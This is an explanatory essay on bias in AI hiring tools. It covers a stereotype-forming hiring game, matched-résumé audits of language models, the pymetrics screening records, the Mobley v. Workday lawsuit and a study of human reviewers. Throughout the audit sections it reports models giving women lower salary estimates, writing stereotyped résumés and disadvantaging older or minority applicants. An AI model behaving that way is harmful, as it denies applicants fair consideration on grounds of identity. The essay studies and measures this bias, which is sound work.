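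After playing the original game, people rated some groups as more competent or caring than others. These ratings show that the game can create stereotypes in people, but they don't measure essentialist belief. To measure that, researchers would need a question like the one about the Zarpie baby, such as whether an Aima child who grew up among Rekus would make a good doctor. Such a question would be easy to add to the end of the game.

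A model could still pass on its rule in essentialist-sounding language. If a model assisting a recruiter writes that "Aimas do well in manual work", it has made a generic statement from one or two cases. The Zarpies experiments suggest that a reader might then form essentialist beliefs about Aimas. Developers would find such a sentence hard to catch with a list of known stereotypes, because the model invented this one.

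### Memory and groups of agents

What a model learns in the game lasts only as long as the conversation, because its parameters don't change. The effect therefore matters most in systems that save what they learn. According to 快刀青衣, hiring tools are changing from programs that score each résumé in isolation into assistants with a memory, which may use past hiring decisions and performance reviews in later recommendations.

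Wu and colleagues took a small step in this direction by running GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash in ReAct, a common framework for agents (models that act through software tools). The agents still scored 1.11 and 1.42. The researchers did not test memory that persists between conversations or agents that learn from one another.

Sharing a memory could make the consequences worse even if no single agent became more biased. Suppose 30 hospitals each use an agent with its own records. Because the direction of the bias depends on early luck, the Aimas might lose the doctors' jobs at one hospital and get most of them at another. If all 30 agents read the same records, one early failure could keep Aimas out of those jobs at every hospital. But shared records would also contain more results, which an agent that explored could use to correct a mistake sooner.

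Researchers could find out which effect is stronger by having many agents play the hiring game, half with shared records and half with separate ones.

### How far the game resembles hiring

Real employers wait months to find out whether someone was a good hire, and the assessment often depends as much on the manager as on the worker. Slow feedback might prevent a model from forming a rule at all, or it might make each of the few results it sees more influential. Nobody has tested either possibility on models in this game.

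The layout of the game may also encourage sorting. The instructions list four villages and then four rows of jobs, one for each class, which makes it easy to match them up. The refugee and military versions also have four groups and four sets of places. People in the original experiment played much the same game, so the layout doesn't explain why models sorted more than they did, unless models pick up on such patterns more readily. But an employer's vacancies aren't arranged in four rows, and the effect may be smaller without that layout. The newest models tested date from 2025, and if the trend within each family has continued, current ones would sort the groups even more.

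As in real hiring, the employer in the game sees how the people it hires turn out but never learns how the rejected applicants would have done. A model that wrongly avoids a group can therefore keep getting good results, with no evidence of its mistake. Checking its decisions one at a time would not reveal the problem either, because each job in Toma City had four equally good applicants, so any choice was defensible. The pattern appears only across dozens of choices, which is why 快刀青衣 advises companies to look at who reaches the interview over months of use.

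## Matched résumés: what changes when only the applicant's identity changes

The applicants in Toma City had no résumés. Researchers use matched-résumé audits to test whether identity still matters when a model can read about an applicant's qualifications. They hold the qualifications constant, change only the signs of the applicant's identity, and compare the results. The method is older than language models. In a well-known 2004 experiment, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent American employers identical résumés under different names to measure the effect of race.

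Matched résumés work even better for testing models than for testing employers. An employer who received the same résumé from both Emily and Lakisha would probably notice. If a model starts each conversation afresh, researchers can give it one résumé under a dozen names and compare its answers. These audits test the direct effect of a model's associations on hiring decisions.

### Twelve versions of each applicant

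Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, started with 2,484 anonymous résumés from a public collection covering 24 fields, such as finance and teaching. They turned each résumé into twelve applications, one from a woman and one from a man in each of six groups: Arab, Asian, Black, Hispanic, Native American and white. The work history, education and skills were word for word the same in all twelve.

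The applications differed in four ways. Each had a name with a title, such as Mrs or Mr, followed by pronouns. A closing clause mentioned memberships and sometimes a language, and was the same for the women and men of each group. The researchers also added stereotyped descriptions, because people writing letters of recommendation tend to describe women as warm and men as forceful. In one pair, Mrs Emily Walker is an "understanding" professional and "people manager", while Mr Ryan Allen is a "technical" professional and "technical lead".

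Five models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek, Llama and Mistral) read every application in two roles. One was an ordinary recruiter working under time pressure with no formal training in avoiding bias. The other was a senior expert trained in fairness who uses standardised methods. In each role, the models estimated a salary, listed ten suitable jobs and wrote a recommendation of up to three sentences.

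All five models gave men a higher average salary in both roles. The gap ranged from $756 to $2,715 a year, or 0.98% to 2.82% of the women's average. Men's average was also higher in all 60 combinations of model, role and racial group, but the six racial groups aren't separate tests because the same gendered descriptions appeared in each.

Race had no such consistent effect. In the ordinary recruiter's role, GPT-3.5 showed statistically reliable differences in 19 of 30 comparisons between racial groups, while Llama showed none. Some of the racial cues were also too weak to test much. Keita and colleagues found that models identified only 8% of the white versions as white, and for most of the rest answered that they couldn't tell.

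### Names or adjectives?

The salary gap could come from the model treating Emily and Ryan differently, or from it assigning a higher salary to a "technical lead" than to a "people manager". To separate these explanations, Keita and colleagues swapped descriptions between some of the men and women in 300 of the résumés. They used only four models because OpenAI had retired GPT-3.5.

| Increase in the salary estimate | From a man's name, title and pronouns | From the men's descriptions | From both |
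|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, ordinary recruiter | −0.41% (not reliable) | 1.03% | 0.62% |
| DeepSeek, ordinary recruiter | 1.47% | 1.03% | 2.50% |
| Llama, ordinary recruiter | 1.33% | 2.34% | 3.67% |
| Mistral, ordinary recruiter | 1.19% | 2.48% | 3.67% |
| GPT-4o mini, senior expert | −0.19% (not reliable) | 1.49% | 1.29% |
| DeepSeek, senior expert | 0.45% (not reliable) | 1.51% | 1.96% |
| Llama, senior expert | 1.99% | 1.68% | 3.67% |
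| Mistral, senior expert | 0.47% (not reliable) | 2.85% | 3.32% |

The descriptions raised the estimate in all eight cases, but the name, title and pronouns reliably raised it in only four. Keita and colleagues say that the name and pronouns account for roughly a third to three fifths of the gap, but they calculated this only for the four cases with a reliable effect, which leaves out the smallest effects. Across all eight cases, a man's name, title and pronouns add an average of about 0.8% and the descriptions about 1.8%, so the name, title and pronouns account for closer to 30% of the gap.

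Only the first column of figures tests for discrimination in the ordinary sense, because it compares the same text from different people. A model that recommends higher pay when a résumé includes the word "decisive" could treat a decisive woman and a decisive man alike. Some of the descriptions, such as "business leader", may be relevant to pay. Pay differences based on wording would still put women at a disadvantage if women's real résumés tended to contain the warmer words, but this experiment can't show whether they do.

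### The researchers' own words

The recommendations seemed to show a familiar stereotype. In every model and both roles, adjectives about women concerned warmth more often than adjectives about men did, by 0.84 to 2.28 percentage points, and concerned agency (assertiveness) less often, by 0.33 to 2.09 points.

But the women's applications already contained warm words and the men's contained assertive ones. If Emily Walker's application describes her as understanding and a model then recommends her as "an understanding administrator", the count of warm adjectives rises even though the model has added no stereotype of its own. The researchers had put the word "strong" only into men's applications, and it alone made up about 65% of the assertive adjectives in the ordinary recruiter's recommendations.

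They therefore deleted from both recommendations in each pair every adjective that appeared in only one of the two applications. Deleting only the words from an applicant's own résumé would have made the comparison unfair, because "strong" would have been removed from the men's recommendations but not the women's. When the models played an ordinary recruiter, the deletions eliminated the difference in warmth for GPT-4o mini and Mistral. About 70% of the difference remained for DeepSeek, so it may have added some warmth itself.

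The experiment with swapped parts supports the same conclusion. Sixteen tests checked whether the name and pronouns changed the share of warm or assertive adjectives, and only one showed a reliable change. In that test, the model described applicants with men's names as slightly less assertive.

The job lists were also less biased than they looked. GPT-4o mini's top five jobs for a man and a woman with the same résumé overlapped only partly. But in a small check with eight résumés, two lists for exactly the same application differed about as much, so most of the variation in that check was random. Across the main experiment, men's first suggested job was managerial slightly more often than women's, by 0.5 to 2.0 percentage points. The men's descriptions included "senior manager", which could easily explain this difference.

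### Audits that favour women

Other audits differ on who benefits. In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (An, Huang and colleagues, 2024), GPT-3.5 gave scores from 0 to 100 to about 361,000 invented résumés for 20 entry-level jobs. The researchers drew each applicant's education, experience and skills at random from realistic distributions and then assigned a name at random. This was meant to make the groups equally qualified on average, although individual résumés were not matched.

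GPT-3.5 scored Black women 0.38 points higher than white men, white women 0.22 points higher and Black men 0.30 points lower. These differences are tiny on a 100-point scale, but because GPT-3.5 usually gave scores in multiples of five, an average drop of 0.30 can mean that about 6 Black men in 100 scored five points lower. If an employer hired everyone who scored at least 80, about 35% of applicants would get a job. Compared with white men, the hiring rate would be 1.4 percentage points lower for Black men, 1.4 percentage points higher for white women and 1.7 percentage points higher for Black women.

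The penalty for Black men is close to what researchers have measured in human employers. Keita and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers sent employers more than 83,000 matched applications, and distinctively Black names lowered the employer contact rate by 2.1 percentage points. However, the model figure depends on an imagined cut-off, whereas the experiment measured employers' actual replies. An and colleagues later repeated their test with five models, according to VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025).

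Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, also found that models slightly favoured women, but in their audit non-white candidates did better too. Karvonen and Marks (2025) found much larger gaps in the same direction. According to Keita and colleagues' summary of that work, simple instructions against bias stopped working once the prompt contained realistic context, and interview rates were then up to 12 points higher for Black and female candidates.

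The clearest result in the other direction comes from Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*. They treated hiring as a search for the most suitable résumés for a job. Their three models produced embeddings, the lists of numbers that Lee and colleagues used to compare stories. The models favoured female names in only 11.1% of cases. In the rest, they either favoured male names or showed no reliable difference.

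Embedding models don't write answers, and developers may have had less reason to train them to avoid discrimination. This could explain why their results differ from those of chatbots, but nobody has tested it. Results vary so much between audits that Brookings' *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* is optimistic in suggesting that tests of openly available models can indicate how companies' private systems behave.

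### Why the results disagree

Whether a model favors women or men can depend on the question it is asked. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) gave 120 real résumés to seven older models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In separate conversations, they asked how qualified each applicant was, whether the model would hire them, and what it would pay them. The models hired women about 14% more often than men with the same résumé and generally rated them as better qualified. Yet five of the seven offered women less money, though the gap was under three cents on the dollar with all industries combined.

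These models favoured women in hiring but men in pay, so an audit of only one would have missed the opposite bias in the other. The same difference could reconcile Keita and colleagues' results with those of Karvonen and Marks, since one audit measured salaries and the other interviews. Keita and colleagues suggest this explanation but did not test it.

It is less clear why the question asked matters so much. Gerszberg and colleagues speculate that a model overcompensates when it seems at risk of giving a biased answer. A question about whether to hire a woman may resemble a test of bias more than a question about her pay does. Another possible explanation is that a salary estimate can be a forecast. Women in the United States earn less than men on average, so a model that predicts pay accurately will reflect some of that gap. This explanation fits the results of Keita and colleagues, who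 asked for estimates, better than those of Gerszberg and colleagues, who asked the models what they would offer. In either case, an employer who uses the figure to set a salary will pay the woman less.

An audit's results also depend on how it signals gender. A first name can also suggest age, education, income or citizenship, so different results for two names aren't always due to gender. Gerszberg and colleagues tested typically male and female names, as well as neutral names followed by pronouns. For two of the models, the pay gap was about twice as large with pronouns. Keita and colleagues used at least 670 full names for each combination of race and gender, which reduced the risk that individual names would skew the results.

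Other details in the prompt can change the results. In An and colleagues' audit, women had a larger advantage when they applied from California or New York than from Florida, Georgia or Texas. The researchers suspect that GPT-3.5 was responding to the states' politics, but five states are too few to show this.

Comparing applicants side by side may again reveal preferences that separate ratings hide. In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* (Rozado, 2026), 22 models chose between pairs of candidates. The models preferred women in every occupation, though the difference for carpenters was not reliable. When models rated the CVs one at a time, they rated women and men nearly equally, according to the Manhattan Institute's *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*. The order of the candidates in the prompt also affected the choice.

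Newer models might favour women more because developers have trained them to avoid sexism. Gaebler and colleagues suspect that post-training caused the preferences they found, but the other audits give this idea mixed support. GPT-3.5, the oldest chatbot in these audits, already gave women higher scores in An and colleagues' test, but it gave men higher salaries in Keita and colleagues' test. Its salary gap in the ordinary recruiter's role was 1.4%, compared with 1.2% for the newer GPT-4o mini. The task seems to have mattered more than the model's age, at least among these older systems.

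### When a model writes the résumé

Researchers supplied the résumés in all these audits. But many applicants now have a chatbot write their résumé, and the chatbot can introduce differences based on the applicant's identity before any employer sees the application.

Douglas Guilbeault, Solène Delecourt and Bhargav Srinivasa Desikan tested this as part of a larger *Nature* study of how women appear online. According to Stanford's *Researchers uncover AI bias against older working women*, they had ChatGPT write more than 34,500 résumés for people with typically male or female names in 54 occupations. They used 16 names for each sex, according to Science News' *Biased online images train AI bots to see women as younger*, which works out to about 20 résumés per name in each occupation.

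On résumés, ChatGPT gave women less work experience and made them 1.6 years younger than men on average, Dylan Walsh of UC Berkeley reports. The researchers found no evidence that women are generally younger than men in American workplaces. But across more than 1.4 million online images and videos, women looked younger than men, especially in high-status and well-paid jobs. The age gap on the résumés is therefore a clear example of a model repeating a false association from its sources.

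The researchers then had ChatGPT score the résumés from 1 to 100. Women's résumés scored lower, and older men's scored highest. The unfairness arose earlier, when ChatGPT invented more experience for men, so the résumés were no longer matched. An honest recruiter would also prefer an applicant with more experience, so the scores are not evidence that ChatGPT judged women unfairly. Real applicants normally supply their own work history, which gives a model less opportunity to invent one.

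### Writing and screening separated

*Automating inequality?*, published in the journal PNAS in November 2026, separates the two stages. Elass (2024) had registered the plan in advance for a team at Bocconi University in Milan, in *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination*. In the plan, the job seeker is described to a model as a woman, as a man, or without any mention of gender.

The published study is also the most up to date of these audits, though some of its models already have successors. Antipov (2026), in *Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ*, lists the six models as Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4.1, GPT-5.4 and versions of Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek. Together, they wrote 35,280 résumés for 98 American occupations, or 60 per model for each occupation.

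The women's résumés more often stressed friendliness, helping colleagues and taking on extra duties, which rarely lead to promotion. The researchers removed names, pronouns and other direct references to gender, then trained a program to guess which résumés the models had written for women. It was right 81% of the time. These results make Keita and colleagues' stereotyped descriptions look more realistic, since models produce similar descriptions themselves. But Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026) points out that the figure applies to the experiment's own texts and doesn't show how often an employer could guess a real applicant's gender.

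The models then scored the résumés. To isolate the effect of gender on scoring, the researchers changed only the applicant's stated gender on a finished résumé, and the models sometimes gave it a different score. The résumé's wording also affected the score. A woman could therefore be disadvantaged both when a model wrote her résumé and when a model scored it.

Giving the models detailed information about an applicant's education and experience made the résumés more alike but did not remove the bias in scoring. The greater similarity supports the doubt about ChatGPT's invented work histories.

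### How opposite gaps cancel out

Across all 98 occupations, women and men scored almost the same. But women scored about 2.7% lower than men in occupations where at most 10% of workers are women, and higher by about the same amount in occupations where more than 80% are women.

Two imaginary occupations show how this works:

| Average score | Women | Men | Women's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrician | 73 | 75 | −2 |
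| Nurse | 75 | 73 | +2 |
| Both occupations | 74 | 74 | 0 |

The average in the last row is correct, but it doesn't describe either job. The model favors men for electrician jobs and women for nursing jobs, in line with the stereotypes.

A two-point gap in scores can keep people from getting interviews. Suppose that scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15, and that employers interview everyone who scores at least 80. Among electricians, 36.9% of men and 32.0% of women get an interview, a gap of 4.9 percentage points. For nurses, the figures are reversed. If equal numbers of men and women apply for each job, 34.5% of each sex get an interview overall, so the system looks fair. The PNAS study's own hiring simulation found a gap of 4.8 points against women in the most male-dominated occupations.

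Real applicants are not spread evenly across jobs, but the average scores of men and women can still hide the problem. If nine in ten women apply to be nurses and nine in ten men apply to be electricians, both sexes have an average score of 74.8. Most people then benefit from the stereotype, but it harms the men who want to be nurses and the women who want to be electricians. If many employers used such a model, it would help keep occupations segregated, and an applicant could face the same penalty at each of them.

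Carlos Carrasco Farré of Toulouse Business School comments in SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026) that a system can seem fair on average without being fair in any particular occupation. He thinks this explains why earlier studies contradicted one another, and it may explain some of those contradictions. Moreno-Okuno and Zamilpa (2026) found the same pattern in more than 14,000 invented CVs from the Mexican labour market. Presenting a woman as a man raised her score for truck-driving jobs, while presenting a man as a woman raised his score for jobs in nursing and primary-school teaching.

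But opposite gaps in different jobs can't account for An and colleagues' results. They split their 20 jobs into those with more women than the median and those with fewer, and women scored higher in both groups. The models Rozado tested also preferred women in every kind of job. Gaps canceling out also doesn't explain why Gerszberg and colleagues got different answers about hiring and pay from the same résumés.

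Averages can also hide a gap when race and gender interact. In An and colleagues' audit, Black applicants as a whole scored only 0.07 points below white applicants. Taking white men as zero, the averages are

$$\frac{0.379-0.303}{2}=0.038 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{0.223+0}{2}\approx 0.112$$

for Black and white applicants respectively. Black women's higher scores offset most of the penalty for Black men, so a test of race alone would have nearly missed it.

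### What applicants learn about their own pay

The six models in the PNAS study also recommended salaries. When the applicant's gender was known, they recommended 1.6% less for women on average, or about $79 a month on a salary of $5,000. In occupations with especially large gender pay gaps, the difference could reach about $186 a month.

The result depended partly on how the applicant's gender was indicated. When only a name indicated it, five of the six models still recommended less for women in occupations with large pay gaps, but GPT-5.4 recommended more for them. An auditor who tested only one current model with one kind of cue could therefore get the direction of the gender difference wrong.

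Such recommendations could affect women even if their employers never use a model. A woman who asks a chatbot what salary to request may take its answer as an objective valuation and ask for less. Scripps News' *Interactive* (2026) reports on a Harvard and MIT analysis of 86,000 AI responses, which found that the same candidate received very different salary advice depending on gender. A woman could be harmed this way without believing that women are worth less or share an inner nature, because she only has to believe the chatbot's estimate of what employers will pay her.

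### Telling a model to be fair

In the PNAS study, adding a request for gender neutrality to the prompt changed almost nothing, so an employer may not be able to solve the problem this way. Asking the models to favour women raised women's scores by more than 20%, many times the original gap, in every kind of occupation.

Changing the prompt did not reliably reduce bias in the other audits either. Keita and colleagues told models to act as a senior expert trained in fairness, but this role reliably narrowed the salary gap between men and women in only 7 of 15 combinations of model and instruction, and widened it in 2. In four of the five models, the role changed the general level of salaries by more than the size of that gap. Gerszberg and colleagues told models to uphold diversity, equity and inclusion, and separately asked them to explain their answers. Neither request consistently reduced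 bias, and asking for an explanation made the models up to 40% less likely to hire anyone. The differences An and colleagues had found in GPT-3.5 remained when the model was given a real job advertisement with an equal-opportunity statement.

Telling a model to ignore information can also backfire. When Keita and colleagues asked for a salary "based on the name only", the gender gap in salaries widened in eight of ten cases, although the models still had the full résumé. The instruction may have increased the influence of the name, which was the only part of the application that revealed gender.

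Removing the name is a better idea, and the Manhattan Institute report recommends hiding demographic information for this reason. Removing names should eliminate the effect in the first column of Keita and colleagues' table, but not the effect of the descriptions. A model could also still respond to the wording that revealed a writer's intended gender in 81% of the PNAS résumés. Other cues can remain too, such as dialect, which changed the jobs that models suggested.

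Employers therefore need to test a system on the jobs they fill. Carrasco Farré recommends auditing one occupation at a time. Matching reduces the number of résumés each audit needs. With scores like those in the example, an auditor who compared different women with different men would need about 880 applicants of each sex for an 80% chance of detecting a two-point gap in one occupation. If the auditor changed only the gender on each résumé, and the resulting score changes had a standard deviation of 5 points across résumés, about 50 résumés would be enough.

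## Hiring systems in use: the pymetrics records, the Workday lawsuit and human review

Outsiders can seldom test employers' hiring systems, because the companies that build them rarely share their data. An exception is pymetrics, which screened applicants for large employers. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, studied its records of 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Their agreement with pymetrics did not allow the company to edit or veto the findings.

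### Screening by games

pymetrics did not use a language model. Applicants played 12 or 16 short online games that measured traits such as processing speed, altruism and willingness to take risks. For each client, the company trained a classifier to tell the play of at least 50 current employees in the job from that of random people in its database. The classifier gave each applicant a score from 0 to 1. By the standard the researchers used, a score above 0.5 counted as a recommendation.

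The classifiers used game results, not names or résumés, so the records can't show whether a model associates women with warmth or a dialect with janitorial work. But the records cover real people who applied to several real employers, which no matched-résumé audit can do. A vendor that sold one language model to many employers would be in much the same position as pymetrics, and anyone auditing the model would face the same problems.

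On average, the classifiers did not recommend 41.8% of applications. Bommasani and colleagues treat these as rejections because each position drew about 2,400 applications, too many for people to read.

### Two jobs fail, their total passes

American regulators compare groups by the impact ratio,

$$r_g=\frac{s_g}{s_{\max}}$$

where $s_g$ is the share of group $g$'s applicants that the employer or its tool selects, and $s_{\max}$ is the share for the most-selected group. A ratio below 0.8 counts as adverse impact if chance is an unlikely explanation. This is the "four-fifths rule". Failing it can start an investigation, but does not prove that an employer broke the law.

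Across all positions combined, pymetrics recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest ratio, between the Black and white rates, is 0.90. This is above the 0.80 threshold of the four-fifths rule, so every group passes. The company's own researchers had reported the same result.

Bommasani and colleagues then analyzed each position separately, as the federal guidelines do. After correcting for the large number of tests, they found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.6% of positions and against Asian applicants in 5.3%. Those positions received 26% of all applications from Black people and 15% of those from Asian people. If the classifiers had recommended both groups at the rate of the most-selected group in each position, another 11,513 applications from Black people and 29,320 from Asian people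 would have gone forward. The Asian figure is larger because Asian people submitted far more applications. As a share of applications to the positions with adverse impact, the shortfall is about 29% for Black applicants and 25% for Asian applicants.

The true number is probably higher, because only about 40% of applicants stated their race. The researchers left out the rest, along with any position where fewer than 30 applicants had stated their race.

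An invented example shows how a total can pass when every job in it fails:

| Job | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 180 of 300 (60%) | 160 of 200 (80%) | 0.75 |
| Finance | 60 of 200 (30%) | 120 of 300 (40%) | 0.75 |
| Both jobs | 240 of 500 (48%) | 280 of 500 (56%) | 0.86 |

The tool recommends Black applicants less often for both jobs, and both gaps are too large to put down to chance. The combined result passes because more of the Black applicants applied for the warehouse job, where the tool recommends most people.

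Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary by the researchers, gives a different example, in which a tool favours Black applicants for warehouse jobs but not for finance jobs. The gaps cancel out, as they did in the PNAS study of résumés. There is little sign of this in the pymetrics records, where only 0.5% of positions showed adverse impact against white applicants. Dilution is a likelier explanation, since most positions passed. If a quarter of a group's applications go to jobs with a ratio of 0.6 and the rest to similar jobs with a ratio of 1, the overall ratio is 0.9.

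Sorting the positions by type of work didn't reveal much more. In computing and mathematical jobs, the ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, just above the limit, even though one in six of those positions failed.

The same summary says that these tools "increase racial bias", which goes beyond the evidence. The study has no record of whom the employers would have chosen without pymetrics. It also doesn't measure how well the applicants would have done the work, so it can't show whether the failing classifiers turned away people who would have succeeded.

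The gaps appeared even though pymetrics tried to remove such differences from each classifier. An outside team paid by the company inspected seven of the classifiers and confirmed that pymetrics had constrained them during training to avoid adverse impact. A classifier could pass a test for adverse impact before launch and fail it later if applicants differ from the people in the test data, but nobody has shown that this happened. Applicants can lose jobs through unequal selection whether or not the system has learned a stereotype. A system can select groups unequally without containing anything like the sentence "women are caring", so unequal selection is poor evidence that it has learned one.

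### One tool, many rejections

Pymetrics used 42 of its classifiers for more than one company, so an applicant rejected by one company was also rejected by any other that used the same classifier. This affected few applicants. More often, different classifiers assessed the same game results, because pymetrics kept each applicant's results for 330 days and reused them. If several classifiers score quick decisions highly, they may all reject someone who plays slowly.

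Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation, as did 4% of those who applied to ten. If every position had independently rejected 41.8% of its applicants, the figures would have been about 3% and 0.02%. This estimate is rough because some positions rejected a much larger share of applicants than others. Bommasani and colleagues made a better estimate using each position's actual rejection rate, but more people were still rejected everywhere they applied than it predicted.

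Bommasani and colleagues also applied their method to the earlier experiment with 83,000 matched applications to large American employers. There, the rate of total rejection closely matched what would be expected if employers decided independently. They suggest that the excess in their own data may therefore be peculiar to shared algorithms. The comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because the invented applicants were equally qualified by design, so employers had little reason to reject the same ones. Real applicants differ in ability, and competent employers would reject many of the same people even if they decided separately. This may explain some of the excess at pymetrics.

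The researchers had pymetrics run a random sample of applicants through 495 classifiers, and 52 of them recommended even the least successful of the 939 applicants with usable results. But people apply to only a handful of jobs. In a simulation where people applied to jobs like those that similar applicants chose, they needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%. If the classifiers' decisions had been independent, 10 applications would have been enough.

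### Do language models reject the same people?

Language models from different companies learn from overlapping text and go through similar post-training, so employers that buy from different vendors could still get matching decisions. Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) tested this in *Monocultural Biases* with ten open models, using a version of each from before post-training and one from after.

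Each prompt described a job opening and two invented candidates, and the model chose one to interview. The researchers gave one candidate eight identities in turn, using names to signal race and gender and a graduation date to signal age. They covered 76 occupations and ran each version of each comparison 20 times, half with the candidates in reverse order. They counted a candidate as "systemically excluded" if at least nine of the ten models chose the other candidate more than half the time.

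The share of candidates who met this definition rose from 5.6% before post-training to 17.3% afterwards. It would be about 1% if each model chose between candidates at random, and 50% if all ten models always agreed, because one of the two candidates in each contest loses.

Most of the increase seems to come from agreement about qualifications. Post-training made the models respond more to how well a candidate's degree, past jobs and skills matched the vacancy. The average correlation between two models' choices, leaving identity aside, rose by 0.38, while the correlation between their biases rose by 0.09.

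Those biases still determined which groups were excluded most often. The exclusion rate was 20.1% for candidates aged 45 to 58 and 14.5% for those aged 35 or under. Post-training lowered the older group's chances in eight of the ten models, by an average of 3.6 percentage points across all ten. Most models preferred Black and female candidates to white and male ones, as in several of the résumé audits, so a check limited to race and gender would have missed older candidates, the group that did worst.

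The 17.3% does not estimate how many people would be unable to find work, because all ten models judged the same two candidates for the same vacancy. A candidate rejected by all ten might have been chosen in another comparison. The models were also fairly small, with at most 35 billion parameters, and they read short profiles instead of full résumés.

### Mobley v. Workday

Age is also central to the best-known lawsuit over automated hiring. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in February 2023. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, he alleges that employers using its screening software rejected him for more than 100 jobs he was qualified for. Some rejections came outside business hours or within an hour of his applying, which he takes as a sign that no person had read the application.

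His main claim is disparate impact, meaning that a practice puts a group at a disadvantage without adequate justification, whether or not anyone intended it. He doesn't have to show that the software contains a stereotype or that anyone at Workday believes one.

Workday replied that it only supplies software and that employers do the hiring. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first complaint in January 2024 but let Mobley amend it. In July 2024 she dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination and rejected the argument that Workday is an employment agency, but let the disparate-impact claims continue. According to the law firm Akin Gump, she found it plausible that employers had given Workday their traditional job of advancing and rejecting candidates. That would make Workday their agent and therefore potentially liable.

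In May 2025 the judge gave preliminary approval for other applicants over 40 to join the age claim, and more than 15,000 have done so. Workday objected that the ruling "relies on allegations, not evidence" (People of Color in Tech, 2026). It then argued that the federal age-discrimination law does not protect job applicants. The judge disagreed in March 2026, according to HR Dive, and in July she refused to let the company appeal immediately. In June she also allowed claims under California law to proceed for applicants across the country, as Miller (2026) reports in *Workday must face nationwide discrimination claims over AI tools*.

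Workday has lost most of these arguments, but nobody has yet proved that its software disadvantaged anyone. Bussing explains in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* that a company asking a judge to dismiss a case argues that the plaintiff would have no legal claim even if everything in the complaint were true. A ruling against the company at that stage settles a point of law and leaves the facts undecided. The plaintiffs will also not have Workday's own bias-testing data as evidence, because the judge ruled in June 2026 that attorney-client privilege protects it, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

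The current dispute is over whether applicants can sue as a group. On 10 November 2026, Workday opposed the plaintiffs' request to represent nationwide classes of applicants with claims about race, sex, age and disability. It also asked the judge to break up the existing group of applicants with age claims. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that two different companies built the three features at issue, that each customer decides whether and how to use them, and that there is no evidence that the software scored the people who joined. The hearing on that group is due on 9 March 2027 (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*). If Workday wins, those applicants will have to bring their claims one by one.

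The pymetrics records give some support to Workday's point about its customers. A total across thousands of jobs can hide a gap between older and younger applicants, or create one if older people tend to apply for jobs that are harder to get. Results for individual jobs would be much better evidence for either side.

### Was a language model involved?

Public accounts of the case appear to leave out whether Workday's tools use a language model. The plaintiffs refer to what the law firm Duane Morris calls "AI and machine learning tools", a term that covers almost any modern screening software. Of the three features, Candidate Skills Match compares a résumé with a job posting, Spotlight measures how well an application fits a vacancy, and Fetch finds past applicants for recruiters. A company could build the first two on embeddings from a language model, like those in Wilson and Caliskan's audit,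 or on something as simple as a list of skills.

Mobley sued Workday less than three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, so chatbots can't have caused most of the rejections in his original complaint. The case matters for language models mainly because it may settle who is liable when a vendor's software screens applicants. So far it has provided no evidence about how language models treat applicants.

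### People checking a biased system's advice

Human review of screening software helps only if the reviewers correct the software's mistakes. Employers often respond to worries about this software by saying that a person makes the final decision. The University of Washington (2025) cites a survey in which 80% of organisations that use AI for hiring said they do not reject anyone without human review.

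Wilson, Sim and colleagues, in *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), tested whether they do. In each scenario, participants had four minutes to read five résumés for a job and choose three people to interview. Two candidates were white men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, depending on the participant's group. These four were about equally qualified. The fifth, who was plainly unsuitable, was included to disguise the study's purpose and catch inattentive participants. Names and memberships, such as a role in an Asian student association, signalled race.

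Because participants chose three people, anyone who avoided the unsuitable candidate had to pick more from one racial group than the other. They made their first choice without advice. In the next three scenarios, they saw recommendations that they believed came from an AI system, but the researchers had set them in advance. One set was neutral, one moderately biased and one extremely biased. The researchers based the moderate level on three real embedding models, which had favoured white candidates about three quarters of the time. They also tested an equal bias in favour of the other racial group. Half of the 16 occupations were well paid, such as nurse practitioner, and half were badly paid, such as housekeeper.

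The analysis covered 528 people and 1,526 scenarios. The table gives the percentage of scenarios in which the system, and then the participants, favoured white candidates:

| Recommendations | System, high-status jobs | People, high-status jobs | System, low-status jobs | People, low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49 | – | 41 |
| Neutral | 50 | 49 | 50 | 54 |
| Moderately pro-white | 74 | 75 | 77 | 70 |
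| Moderately against white candidates | 26 | 25 | 24 | 23 |
| Always white | 100 | 90 | 100 | 85 |
| Never white | 0 | 9 | 0 | 14 |

Without advice, people showed no reliable racial preference. When the advice was moderately biased, which is the realistic case, their choices did not differ reliably from the system's, so human review removed essentially none of the bias. When the advice was extremely biased, their choices were less biased than the system's, but only by 9 to 15 percentage points.

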